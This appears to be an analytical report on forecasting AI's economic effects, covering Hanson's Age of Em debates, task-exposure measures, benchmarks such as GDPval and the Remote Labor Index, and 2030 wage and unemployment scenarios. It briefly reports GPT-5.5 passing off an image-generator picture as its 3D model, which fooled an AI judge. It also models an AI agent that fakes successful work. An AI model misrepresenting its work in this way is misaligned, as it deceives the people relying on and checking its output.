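Caplan (2016) published ten criticisms of the book and called its reasoning "not very rigorous". He was especially scornful of the monthly doubling, for which Hanson had offered two arguments. The first was that a 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in about five weeks. The second was that growth accelerated sharply when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

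Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, would slow such an economy, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that people could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks much faster growth is impossible, but it does little to support a doubling time of one month. Two jumps are a tiny sample, and the printer calculation leaves out the mines and factories that supply the printer.

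Caplan's other main objection concerned who would be copied. Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as people do because they are copies of people. But he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. In a later post, Caplan (2016) wrote that simple standard theories were "not enough to even get started", because no such theory predicts who gets emulated.

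Hanson replied that the best guide to ems is the most productive people alive today, who are not especially docile. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan picked 23 statements and concluded that the book was about 80 percent wrong. Hanson set aside four statements that Caplan had misread, could not judge or disputed only over a word. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements arose from his belief that ems would be robot-like, and not counting them as disagreements lowers the figure to 31 percent.

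Neither man was a neutral judge, and 23 statements is a small sample. Still, the audit exposes a weakness of the method. A book may draw hundreds of conclusions about different parts of life, but if many of them rest on the same assumption, an error in that assumption can make all of those conclusions wrong.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the objection further in *Book Review* (2016). He expected firms to drug and alter ems until they had no thoughts beyond the task in front of them. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that supposedly wasteful human traits are useful at work. He argued that people who take breaks get more done, people whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and workers who attend to relationships often do better than those who attend only to tasks. His evidence is relevant but limited, because it comes from workers whose minds nobody could edit.

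Borrowing from many subjects also creates many chances for error. During the argument with Caplan, Hanson wrote a quick summary of research on slavery for his blog. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called some of the summary's statements "simply wrong" and others open to dispute. The summary was not part of the book, for which Hanson had more time to check his sources. But the book draws on so many fields that few readers could check more than one or two of them.

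### What happened to the software project

Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a broadly sympathetic review of Hanson's book, says that one of the book's most uncertain assumptions is that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. If researchers understood it sooner, other AI could arrive before ems. Hanson's next project, the three-year study of AI as accumulated software, examined one such case. Open Philanthropy hoped it would lead to a book.

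The book does not seem to have appeared. Hanson's publication list, *Robin D. Hanson*, runs to July 2022, three years after the grant period was due to end. It includes neither the book nor any article that carries out the planned analysis. It does include a 2018 expanded edition of *The Age of Em* and a 2020 statistical study with Keller Scholl of past automation in US jobs. By April 2022, Hanson was writing a book about aliens, according to EA Forum's *Robin Hanson*.

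Hanson may have become more interested in other subjects, so the missing book is weak evidence against his method. The book's premise, that future AI will resemble today's software, may also have been less fruitful. Cheap copies of human minds would be so unlike anything that exists now that even simple theories give striking results. If AI resembles today's software, simple theories yield much less, and detailed models of software cost matter more.

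Open Philanthropy had identified that assumption as a risk in advance. When Hanson announced the grant in 2016 and asked how future software might differ from past software, several readers who replied pointed to neural networks, which programmers train on huge collections of data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. One reader expected people to test such software by watching what it did, since they could no longer understand it by inspecting it. Another suggested that the cost of gathering training data for each task would change the economics of AI.

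The readers were right that training would matter, and the most capable trained systems of 2026 are general models. A single model can now write programs, draft contracts and prove theorems. Hanson, by contrast, said in Bergal and Long's *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview for the research group AI Impacts, that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. General models may contain many specialised mechanisms, but nobody had to build and sell each one as separate software. Hanson's premise about how AI would develop, and what it would cost, has therefore held up poorly.

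The wage argument in *The Age of Em* applies to trained models better than most of the book does. Trained models are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, as ems would be, and several competing companies make them. The book's predictions about clans, religion and friendship depend on ems having human minds, so we have no good reason to apply them to trained models.

Hanson's expectations about timing have done no better. Before the book came out, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had advanced in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In the 2019 interview he still put human-level AI at least a century away, arguing that innovation mostly consists of many small steps and that the current boom looked like earlier ones.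 *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expected a transition to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

By late 2026 the estimate of a century or more looks badly wrong, because progress of 5 to 10 percent every twenty years is too slow to explain what has happened since 2019. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Important gaps remain, since Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes models struggling with complex real-world tasks.

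Hanson may still be right that AI advances through many small steps, since small steps can follow each other quickly. But he was wrong to assume that the pace would stay roughly the same. In the interview he acknowledged that past experience is a good guide only while researchers have similar tools, problems and incentives. Large-scale training changed the tools and attracted money that changed the incentives.

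### A dispute about agency theory

Even when a suitable body of theory exists, careful people can disagree about what it implies for AI. Agency theory is the economics of a "principal", typically an employer, who relies on an "agent", such as an employee, but cannot fully observe what the agent does. In 2019 Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether the theory supports fears of an AI catastrophe.

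Hanson described the exchange to Bergal and Long. He thought Christiano was arguing that agency problems become worse when the agent is very smart, so relying on very smart AI would end badly. Hanson objected that research on agency contains no such result. Christiano replied that he was worried about the redistribution of wealth, not an agency problem. This baffled Hanson, who had thought the argument was entirely about agency.

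A textbook model helps to explain the disagreement. An agent succeeds with probability p if it works properly and q if it does not, and working properly costs it c. The principal sees only whether the agent succeeds. It can pay a bonus for success but cannot fine the agent for failure. To make proper work worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least c/(p − q). After subtracting the cost of working, the agent keeps on average

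agency rent = c × q / (p − q)

Intelligence does not appear in the formula, which supports Hanson's reading, but it could change p and q. If c is 10, p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the rent is 10. If a smarter agent succeeds more often when it works properly, raising p to 0.9, the rent falls to 8. If it instead becomes better at making bad work look like success, raising q to 0.7 while p stays at 0.8, the rent rises to 70.

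The theory is therefore compatible with either view. Much depends on whether intelligence helps an AI more with doing the work or with faking it, which probably varies between jobs. For example, a customer can test whether a program runs but may never find out whether strategic advice was good. Hanson is right that anyone who expects smarter agents to cause worse problems has to argue for it, because the standard theory does not imply it. However, economists have mostly studied human agents, whose intelligence varies much less than the possible gap between people and advanced AI, so the absence of a known effect among humans is only weak evidence about AI.

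The agency model is also relevant to the worry about wealth. If AI agents did most of the work in an economy, even a modest rent on each job could add up to a large share of income for the AI systems or whoever controlled them. Hanson replied that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he saw no reason to expect a larger or more sudden shift from AI. In this model, the size of the shift depends heavily on q, the chance that bad work passes for good, which nobody can yet measure for AI that does most human jobs.

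## Measuring how much human work AI can do

To calculate how AI will affect wages or growth, economists first need to estimate the share of human work that AI can do. Published estimates range from 14 percent to more than half, in large part because researchers measure different things. Some rate descriptions of tasks, some count what people already use AI for, and some give AI a piece of work and judge the result.

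### Rating task descriptions

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, based on judgements about whole occupations. Most researchers now start from individual tasks, usually taken from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists nearly 19,000 tasks across about 1,000 occupations.

As Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, define it, a task is exposed if a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks into three classes. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot is enough, and exposed through software if someone would first have to build more software around the model. Otherwise it is not exposed. The formula for an occupation is

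exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed through software

Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, two of them directly exposed and four exposed through software. If tasks exposed through software count half, the occupation's exposure is 0.4. It would be 0.2 if only direct exposure counted, and 0.6 if both classes counted in full.

On these ratings, a chatbot alone could greatly speed up about 15 percent of US work tasks. Adding software raises the share to 47 percent in the human ratings and 56 percent in GPT-4's ratings.

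The weight of one half is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 results with other weights. They also had seven newer models rate the tasks again, under rules that assume AI can browse the web and use office software. They then combined the ratings to fit records of how people use Claude. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

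| Weight on exposure through software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

Whether the newer ratings classify more or fewer workers as exposed depends entirely on the weight. The weight reflects a judgment about how much to count software that nobody has built yet as part of what AI can do today, so no data can determine what it should be.

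Ratings take little effort to collect and cover the whole economy, but they are made without anyone performing the tasks. The human raters knew language models well and most of the occupations much less well, and they agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of the classifications. Eloundou and colleagues also barely adjusted for how much each task matters to the job, which gave barbers a surprisingly high score. More fundamentally, they acknowledge that much of the analysis fails if a job is more than the sum of its listed tasks, for example because it requires skills that nobody writes down.

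### Counting what people use AI for

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic proposed a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in a sample of work-related Claude use and was classed as exposed in the 2023 ratings. It scores 1 if people hand it over to Claude completely, 0.5 if Claude only assists them, and a value in between if they do both. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. If workers spend 40 percent of their time on a task that Claude does completely, 20 percent on one it assists with, and the rest on tasks that never appear in the sample, the occupation scores 0.5.

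Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers reach 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. The average across all occupations is 14 percent, which Korinek and colleagues use as their starting point for 2026. The average is 22 percent in office-type jobs and 1 percent elsewhere.

A score of zero is hard to interpret. For example, the 2023 ratings list authorising drug refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw no one using Claude for it. Perhaps the law or the pharmacy's software prevents it, or doctors use another company's product. A task also scores zero if the 2023 raters thought AI could not do it, even if AI has since learned to do it and many people now use Claude for it.

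High scores can also mislead, because a task that passes the threshold counts for everyone in the occupation, even if only a few of them use AI for it. The model of Korinek and colleagues corrects for this with a separate value of 0.10 for actual use, which brings the total down to 1.4 percent of all work.

Their scenarios also switch measures between 2026 and 2030. The 2026 figure comes from observed use, but they chose the 2030 figures to span the range of the 2023 feasibility ratings. Even in the extreme scenario, therefore, AI in 2030 can affect about as much work as raters in 2023 already thought possible with added software. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.5 may reflect the change of measure rather than progress in AI.

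### Testing AI on pieces of work

A more direct approach is to give AI the work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three sets of tests that do this.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list while meeting World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better of the two or declare a tie. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won or tied 74 percent of the time.

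The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it includes 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best score rose from 2.5 percent at launch to 15.8 percent in July 2026, less than a year later. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score.

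One project requires a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model could see this, but an AI judge that the Center tried could not reliably operate the design software. That judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent.

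In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74 percent and the best on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video and 3D work, which they do less well. The gap shows how far a forecaster could go wrong by treating either score as a measure of how much work AI can do overall.

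Both tests also supply all the necessary information at the start and accept a single submission. Workers have to find out what a client wants, search through disorganised files and respond to changes. A third test in the comparison, APEX-Agents, includes some of this disorder by hiding the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. Its tasks, from banking, consulting and corporate law, take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the designers deliberately made these tasks hard for AI.

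An AI's success rate on separate tasks can overstate how well it would do a whole job. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, and an AI gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole project only 35 percent of the time unless someone catches the errors. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent can therefore matter more than most of the earlier progress. Also, no one in these tests is answerable for mistakes, as a lawyer or an engineer would be.

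### A simulated worker

Tests like GDPval are too expensive to cover every occupation. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. In July 2026 they released an alternative, EconEvals, which has two parts.

The first is a set of cheap tests built from real questions that people have put to chatbots, with AI-written questions for activities where real ones are scarce. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an older model. Of the ten models tested, gpt-oss-120b, a free model from OpenAI, did best. These comparisons rank the models but don't measure how much work any of them could do. The ten exclude some of the most expensive models, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

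The second part is more useful for forecasting. A language model plays a worker who has access to a chatbot. It divides a task into steps, estimates how long each step takes now and would take with the chatbot, and adds up the time saved. The researchers run this three times and take the median.

An ordinary rating estimates that a restaurant host would save 80 to 100 percent of the time spent taking reservations, presumably because the whole task looks digital. The simulated worker's estimate is 0 to 25 percent. Updating a waiting list and calling people back, for example, takes the host several minutes, and a chatbot saves little of that time unless someone connects it to the restaurant's own system.

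In the simulation, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6 percent of occupations across the economy, compared with 68.7 percent based on ratings. Apart from the need for physical presence, the main obstacles are privacy and companies' closed systems. The step-by-step estimates are easier to check than a bare rating, but they are still a language model's opinion, since nobody timed a real worker. They also cover only chatbots, not AI agents that can operate software themselves.

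### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time called its time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

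When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading model had a horizon of about an hour at a 50 percent success rate, and the leading horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach eight hours, a full working day, around the end of 2026. At an 80 percent success rate, the same model's horizon was about 15 minutes.

Using this trend to estimate what fraction of all tasks AI can do, by counting those shorter than the horizon, assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption on the Remote Labor Index and found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The time horizon tracks progress well in software,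 where METR developed it, but poorly in the rest of the economy.

### What AI can do, what people use it for, and what is worth paying for

In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings class 94 percent of the work as feasible for AI, while observed exposure is 33 percent. Some of that gap may close as people learn to use AI. But some of the feasible work may not be worth giving to AI at all, because the AI costs money, someone has to check the result, and a person has to redo the task if it fails. The expected cost of trying AI first is

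cost of AI + cost of checking + chance of failure × cost of a person doing the task

Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour, a task takes an hour by hand, and an AI attempt costs $2. If the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time and checking takes 15 minutes, the expected cost is $2 for the attempt, $15 for checking, and $12 for redoing failed work by hand. The total is $29, less than half the cost of doing the task by hand. If the AI succeeds half the time and checking takes 30 minutes, the expected cost is $62, slightly more than doing the task by hand. AI can do 94 percent of the job, and people use it for 33 percent. If half of the feasible work is like the first case and half like the second, AI is worth paying for on 47 percent of the job. The last figure depends on invented numbers, but any realistic ones would also make it differ from the other two.

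The Remote Labor Index provides real prices for a rough version of this calculation. Clients originally paid an average of about $600 per project. A client who tried Claude Fable 5 first, and hired a freelancer only when it failed, would avoid that fee on 15.8 percent of projects, saving an average of about $95 per project. The Center for AI Safety let the model spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent close to that limit, trying AI on every project would lose money, even before counting the cost of checking the work. At that level of spending, the client would break even if the model succeeded on 25 percent of projects. A sensible client would pick the projects that AI is most likely to complete, so AI can be worth paying for on some projects well before it saves money on average.

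Success rates also don't measure how many turns a model takes to finish a task. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

For most jobs, nobody has jointly measured AI's reliability, its cost and the time needed to check its work. Wan and colleagues found that people make little or no use of Claude for 79 percent of the tasks on which AI could save substantial time. They take this as a sign that use lags behind potential, as it did with earlier technologies. That is plausible, but the figure would be the same if many of those time savings were too small or unreliable to be worth the trouble.

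### Why the figures date

Economists were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026, although the raters had in mind chatbots that could not operate other software. Mouchel and colleagues' new ratings differ greatly from the 2023 ones for some occupations.

| Occupation | 2023 exposure | 2026 exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
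| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The rating for paediatricians fell because the method changed, not because AI got worse at helping them. The newer rules base the rating on whatever takes up most of a task's time, which is often an examination or a conversation. The newer models are also more likely to class a task as directly exposed, and much less likely to count software that does not exist. Because the rules, models and instructions all changed together, readers cannot use the table to separate progress in AI from the change of method.

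Test scores go out of date even faster. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sixfold from 2.5 percent at launch, and a forecaster who had treated the launch score as lasting would have been badly wrong within a year. Mouchel and colleagues designed their own index so that a computer can update it on a schedule, rating a task again only when the relevant news and research change.

Frequent updates keep measures of current AI accurate, but nobody can yet test near-human-level AI. Forecasters may therefore learn more from the order in which AI takes over tasks than from the current total, since the order suggests which tasks will remain for people. When tasks that require further software count half, as is usual, the 2023 and 2026 ratings rank occupations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation falls to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts, so the order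 is uncertain for forecasts of what AI can do without further software.

### Labour forecasting as a machine-learning problem

Machine learning researchers have long studied how to make predictions when conditions keep changing. In *Position*, Lee (2026) argues that they should treat predicting AI's effect on labour as a core problem of their own, alongside economists. Existing methods estimate relationships from past data, but AI is changing the tasks and occupations those relationships describe. Firms also adopt AI where they expect it to be most profitable, so results from early adopters may not hold for other firms.

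Lee proposes extending tests from single tasks to whole sequences of work, including teams of AI agents with a manager who checks their output. People who know the occupation would decide what counts as acceptable work, and machine-learning researchers would run and update the tests. This would address the weakness that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index share, although realistic workplaces are expensive to build.

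He also proposes public competitions in which teams forecast employment, wages or AI adoption from the same data and are scored as the results come in. One suitable rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event doesn't happen, a team that gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81 and a team that gave it 60 percent scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalizes false confidence. No one has tested exposure figures this way, because they don't predict a particular event by a particular date.

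A third proposal is to simulate labour markets with language models acting as workers. Researchers have built a model of New York City with 8.4 million such agents and compared its overall behaviour with official statistics. Unlike historical datasets, simulations can cover conditions that have never occurred. But as Lee acknowledges, the simulated workers may reproduce the quirks of the language model instead of the behaviour of real people, and the results are likely to change with the wording of the instructions.

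Some economists would object that their own methods are sufficient, or that markets will adjust without forecasts. Lee answers the second objection well by pointing out that firms deciding whether to invest and workers deciding whether to retrain already rely on forecasts, so the choice is between better and worse ones. The case for machine learning is less certain because its methods also learn from past data, and Lee concedes that they have limits when the future differs from the past. The competitions are his most promising idea because they would judge economists' models and machine-learning models by the same results, though some of those results would take years to arrive.

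## Calculating effects on output, wages and unemployment

Once economists have estimated how much work AI can do, they can calculate its effect on output in one line. Effects on wages and unemployment are harder to calculate, because they depend on who receives the gain and on how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) contains the best-known short calculation. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which a technology that makes an activity slightly cheaper raises productivity in the whole economy by the cost saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy.

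Acemoglu began with the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Weighted by pay, 19.9 percent of US work was exposed. Maja Svanberg and others had found that firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of the exposed work in computer vision, and he applied that figure to AI in general over ten years. For the saving in labour costs he averaged two trials, one of professional writing and one of customer support, and got 27 percent. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of the work concerned. The gain in total factor productivity is therefore

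0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. The first draft gave 0.71 percent and the published version 0.66 percent. This is the total for ten years, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stressed when the draft came out, so the yearly gain is only about 0.07 percent. The two are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares the ten-year total with a scenario in which GDP grows 18 percent a year, and describes the difference as 25-fold. On a yearly basis it is about 250-fold.

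Acemoglu suspects that even 0.7 percent is too high. The trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Diagnosing a cough is harder because the answer depends on a lot of context and people may never find out whether it was right. He expects smaller savings on such work, which lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.55 percent. GDP would rise by more than productivity because firms would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP increase as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

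More capable AI would change every input except labour's share of costs. Suppose that AI could affect half of all work, that 60 percent of this were worth automating, and that labour costs on it fell by half. The gain would be 8.6 percent, twelve times Acemoglu's figure. The input most in need of revision is probably his estimate that 23 percent of the work AI could affect is worth automating. It is based on vision systems that each firm had to build for its own use, whereas the developer of a general model can spread the cost over millions of users.

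Even with better inputs, Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as the changes get larger, and it does not determine how workers and owners of capital divide the gain.

### What the 2026 model assumes

Korinek and colleagues start from the same multiplication. Their modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate but happens faster. AI does 4 percent of all work by 2030, compared with 4.6 percent after ten years in his estimate, and saves about as much on each task. Productivity rises by 0.7 percent in both.

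The model extends Acemoglu's formula. It divides workers into the 62.4 percent in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and everyone else. In the model, AI can affect only the first group's work. Six quantities describe AI and its effect on workers.

| Quantity | Evidence so far | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
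| Share of that work done with AI | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (logarithmic) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for a job in the other group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The first three quantities are the AI inputs of the one-line model and rest on the same evidence. An estimate of the gain per task from conversations with Claude was 1.6, about four times the figures from field trials. A gain of 1.6 would mean that people get nearly five times as much done.

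The fourth quantity comes from records of Claude use. People hand the whole task over in about half of their use of the chat application and about three quarters of use through software that firms connect to Claude. The economists treat handing over a task as replacing a worker, although a worker can delegate a task such as writing an email and keep their job.

The figure for new tasks comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's history of the US economy. New tasks kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared about half as fast until 2017. No one knows whether AI will continue this pattern. Acemoglu told MIT that we don't yet know where the new tasks will come from.

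The last quantity measures how easily workers can change occupation. US household surveys give 0.17 for normal times. Fitting the model to managers and professionals alone would give about 0.09, because only 10 percent of them leave cognitive work when they find a job after unemployment, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. Changing occupation is presumably even harder when many people try to do it at once, so the two more disruptive scenarios use 0.08 and 0.04.

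The household surveys also provide the size of the two groups, the normal unemployment rate and how quickly people find jobs. All the measurements describe the past or present, so every value for 2030 is an assumption, and the differences between the scenarios come entirely from those assumptions.

Three more parameters are the same in every scenario, and there is little evidence for their values. One is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the economists set at 0.5. The other two, which have large effects on the results, determine how much capital increases when its return rises and how fast the wages of cognitive workers adjust.

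### The extreme scenario, step by step

In the extreme scenario AI can affect half of all work, and people use it for 60 percent of that half:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

AI therefore does 30 percent of all the work in the economy. All of AI's work is cognitive, and cognitive work is 62.4 percent of the total, so AI does 0.30 / 0.624, or 48 percent, of cognitive work. It replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten, so it takes over 27 percent of all the work people used to do.

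AI in this scenario could do 80 percent of cognitive work if everyone used it wherever possible, but it could not do any physical work. In offices, this would be close to near-human-level AI. Anthropic thinks the scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

The effect on the labour share is easiest to follow with $100 of income.

1. Before AI, workers receive $60 and the owners of capital receive $40.
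2. Machines take over 27 percent of the workers' tasks, for which workers used to earn $16.20.
3. AI makes these tasks 55 percent cheaper. Customers buy more of them, but with an elasticity of 0.5 the extra purchases do not make up for the lower price. Spending on them falls by a third, to $10.90.
4. That money now goes to the owners of the machines, who receive $50.90 in total.
5. Firms need far more capital, so its yearly return before depreciation rises from 11.5 percent to 13.3 percent. Because firms cannot easily replace capital with labour, its owners' share grows again, to $54.80.

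Workers are left with $45.20, a labour share of 45 percent.

The same numbers lead to GDP. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in the return on capital brings forth 3 percent more of it, so a return about 16 percent higher means 56 percent more capital. Total income from capital is then 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Since this income is now 54.8 percent of output instead of 40 percent, output must be

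1.81 × 40 / 54.8 = 1.32

times what it would have been, which is the 32 percent gain. Workers as a group get 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger. That is almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so the owners of capital receive the entire gain.

The amount of new capital is the least believable part of this scenario. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports that GDP at the start of 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times yearly output, so 56 percent more capital would cost around $66 trillion, or two years of US output. Investors would have to supply most of this in about three years. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that saving at historical rates would not finance this much capital, but they argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms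 can build in a year or two.

If capital grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its return, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. The response of capital to its return, which is unrelated to what AI can do, therefore determines whether the average worker gains or loses.

### The three scenarios compared

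The next table gives the main results for the start of 2030. Wages are relative to the same year without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
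| Average wage | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over several years, which few people would notice. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent it reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Even so, unemployment remains at a level that would seem normal today.

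In the extreme scenario, AI does two and a half times as much work as in the substantial scenario but adds ten times as much unemployment. The economists also assumed that AI replaces people more often, that no new tasks appear, and that changing occupation is harder. These changes need not occur together, and very capable AI might create plenty of new work for people while mediocre AI might create none.

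Korinek and colleagues test one such mixture. They keep the AI of the substantial scenario but use the extreme scenario's values for worker replacement, new tasks and job search, and assume that capital responds slowly. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher, but workers lose income equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Fully compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. This may be worse for workers than the extreme scenario, where the gain is much larger than the losses.

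Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so economic data from 2026 cannot show which is closest to the truth.

### Why some wages rise and others fall

For small changes, the model's equation for the average wage is

rise in average wage ≈ share of work done with AI × gain per task − ⅔ × rise in the return on capital

The fraction is capital's share of income divided by labour's, or 40/60. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all work with a gain of 0.45, which would raise the average wage by about 5.5 percent if the return on capital stayed the same. But the return rises by 4.6 percent, so the average wage rises by only 1.9 percent by the exact equations, before the model accounts for delays in changing jobs.

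The number of jobs that AI replaces does not appear in this equation and affects the average wage only indirectly, by increasing the demand for capital. The greatest risk to the average worker is therefore AI that replaces many people but saves little money, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Firms then need a lot of new capital to replace workers, but there is hardly any gain to share.

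The average also combines very different results for the two groups. In the extreme scenario, cognitive work becomes cheap and other work becomes relatively scarce. Faster design and permitting, for example, could lead to more building projects and raise demand for construction workers. Wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third, while the total pay of cognitive workers falls by 31 percent because fewer of them have jobs and those who do earn less.

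A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, could replace cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. But governments have never made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology, and the model leaves out the political question of whether they would.

### Where the unemployment comes from

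In the extreme scenario, about 13 of every 100 people in the US labour force lose cognitive jobs by 2030. Around 5 of them find work in other occupations by that year, and the remaining 8 add to unemployment. This raises the unemployment rate among cognitive workers to nearly one in five.

This figure depends on how fast wages fall. If firms could cut wages for cognitive work immediately, they would keep most of their staff at much lower pay. Wages start above the level at which everyone would have a job, and the economists therefore tried several values for the share of that gap that remains after a year.

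| Part of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| 0.5 (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
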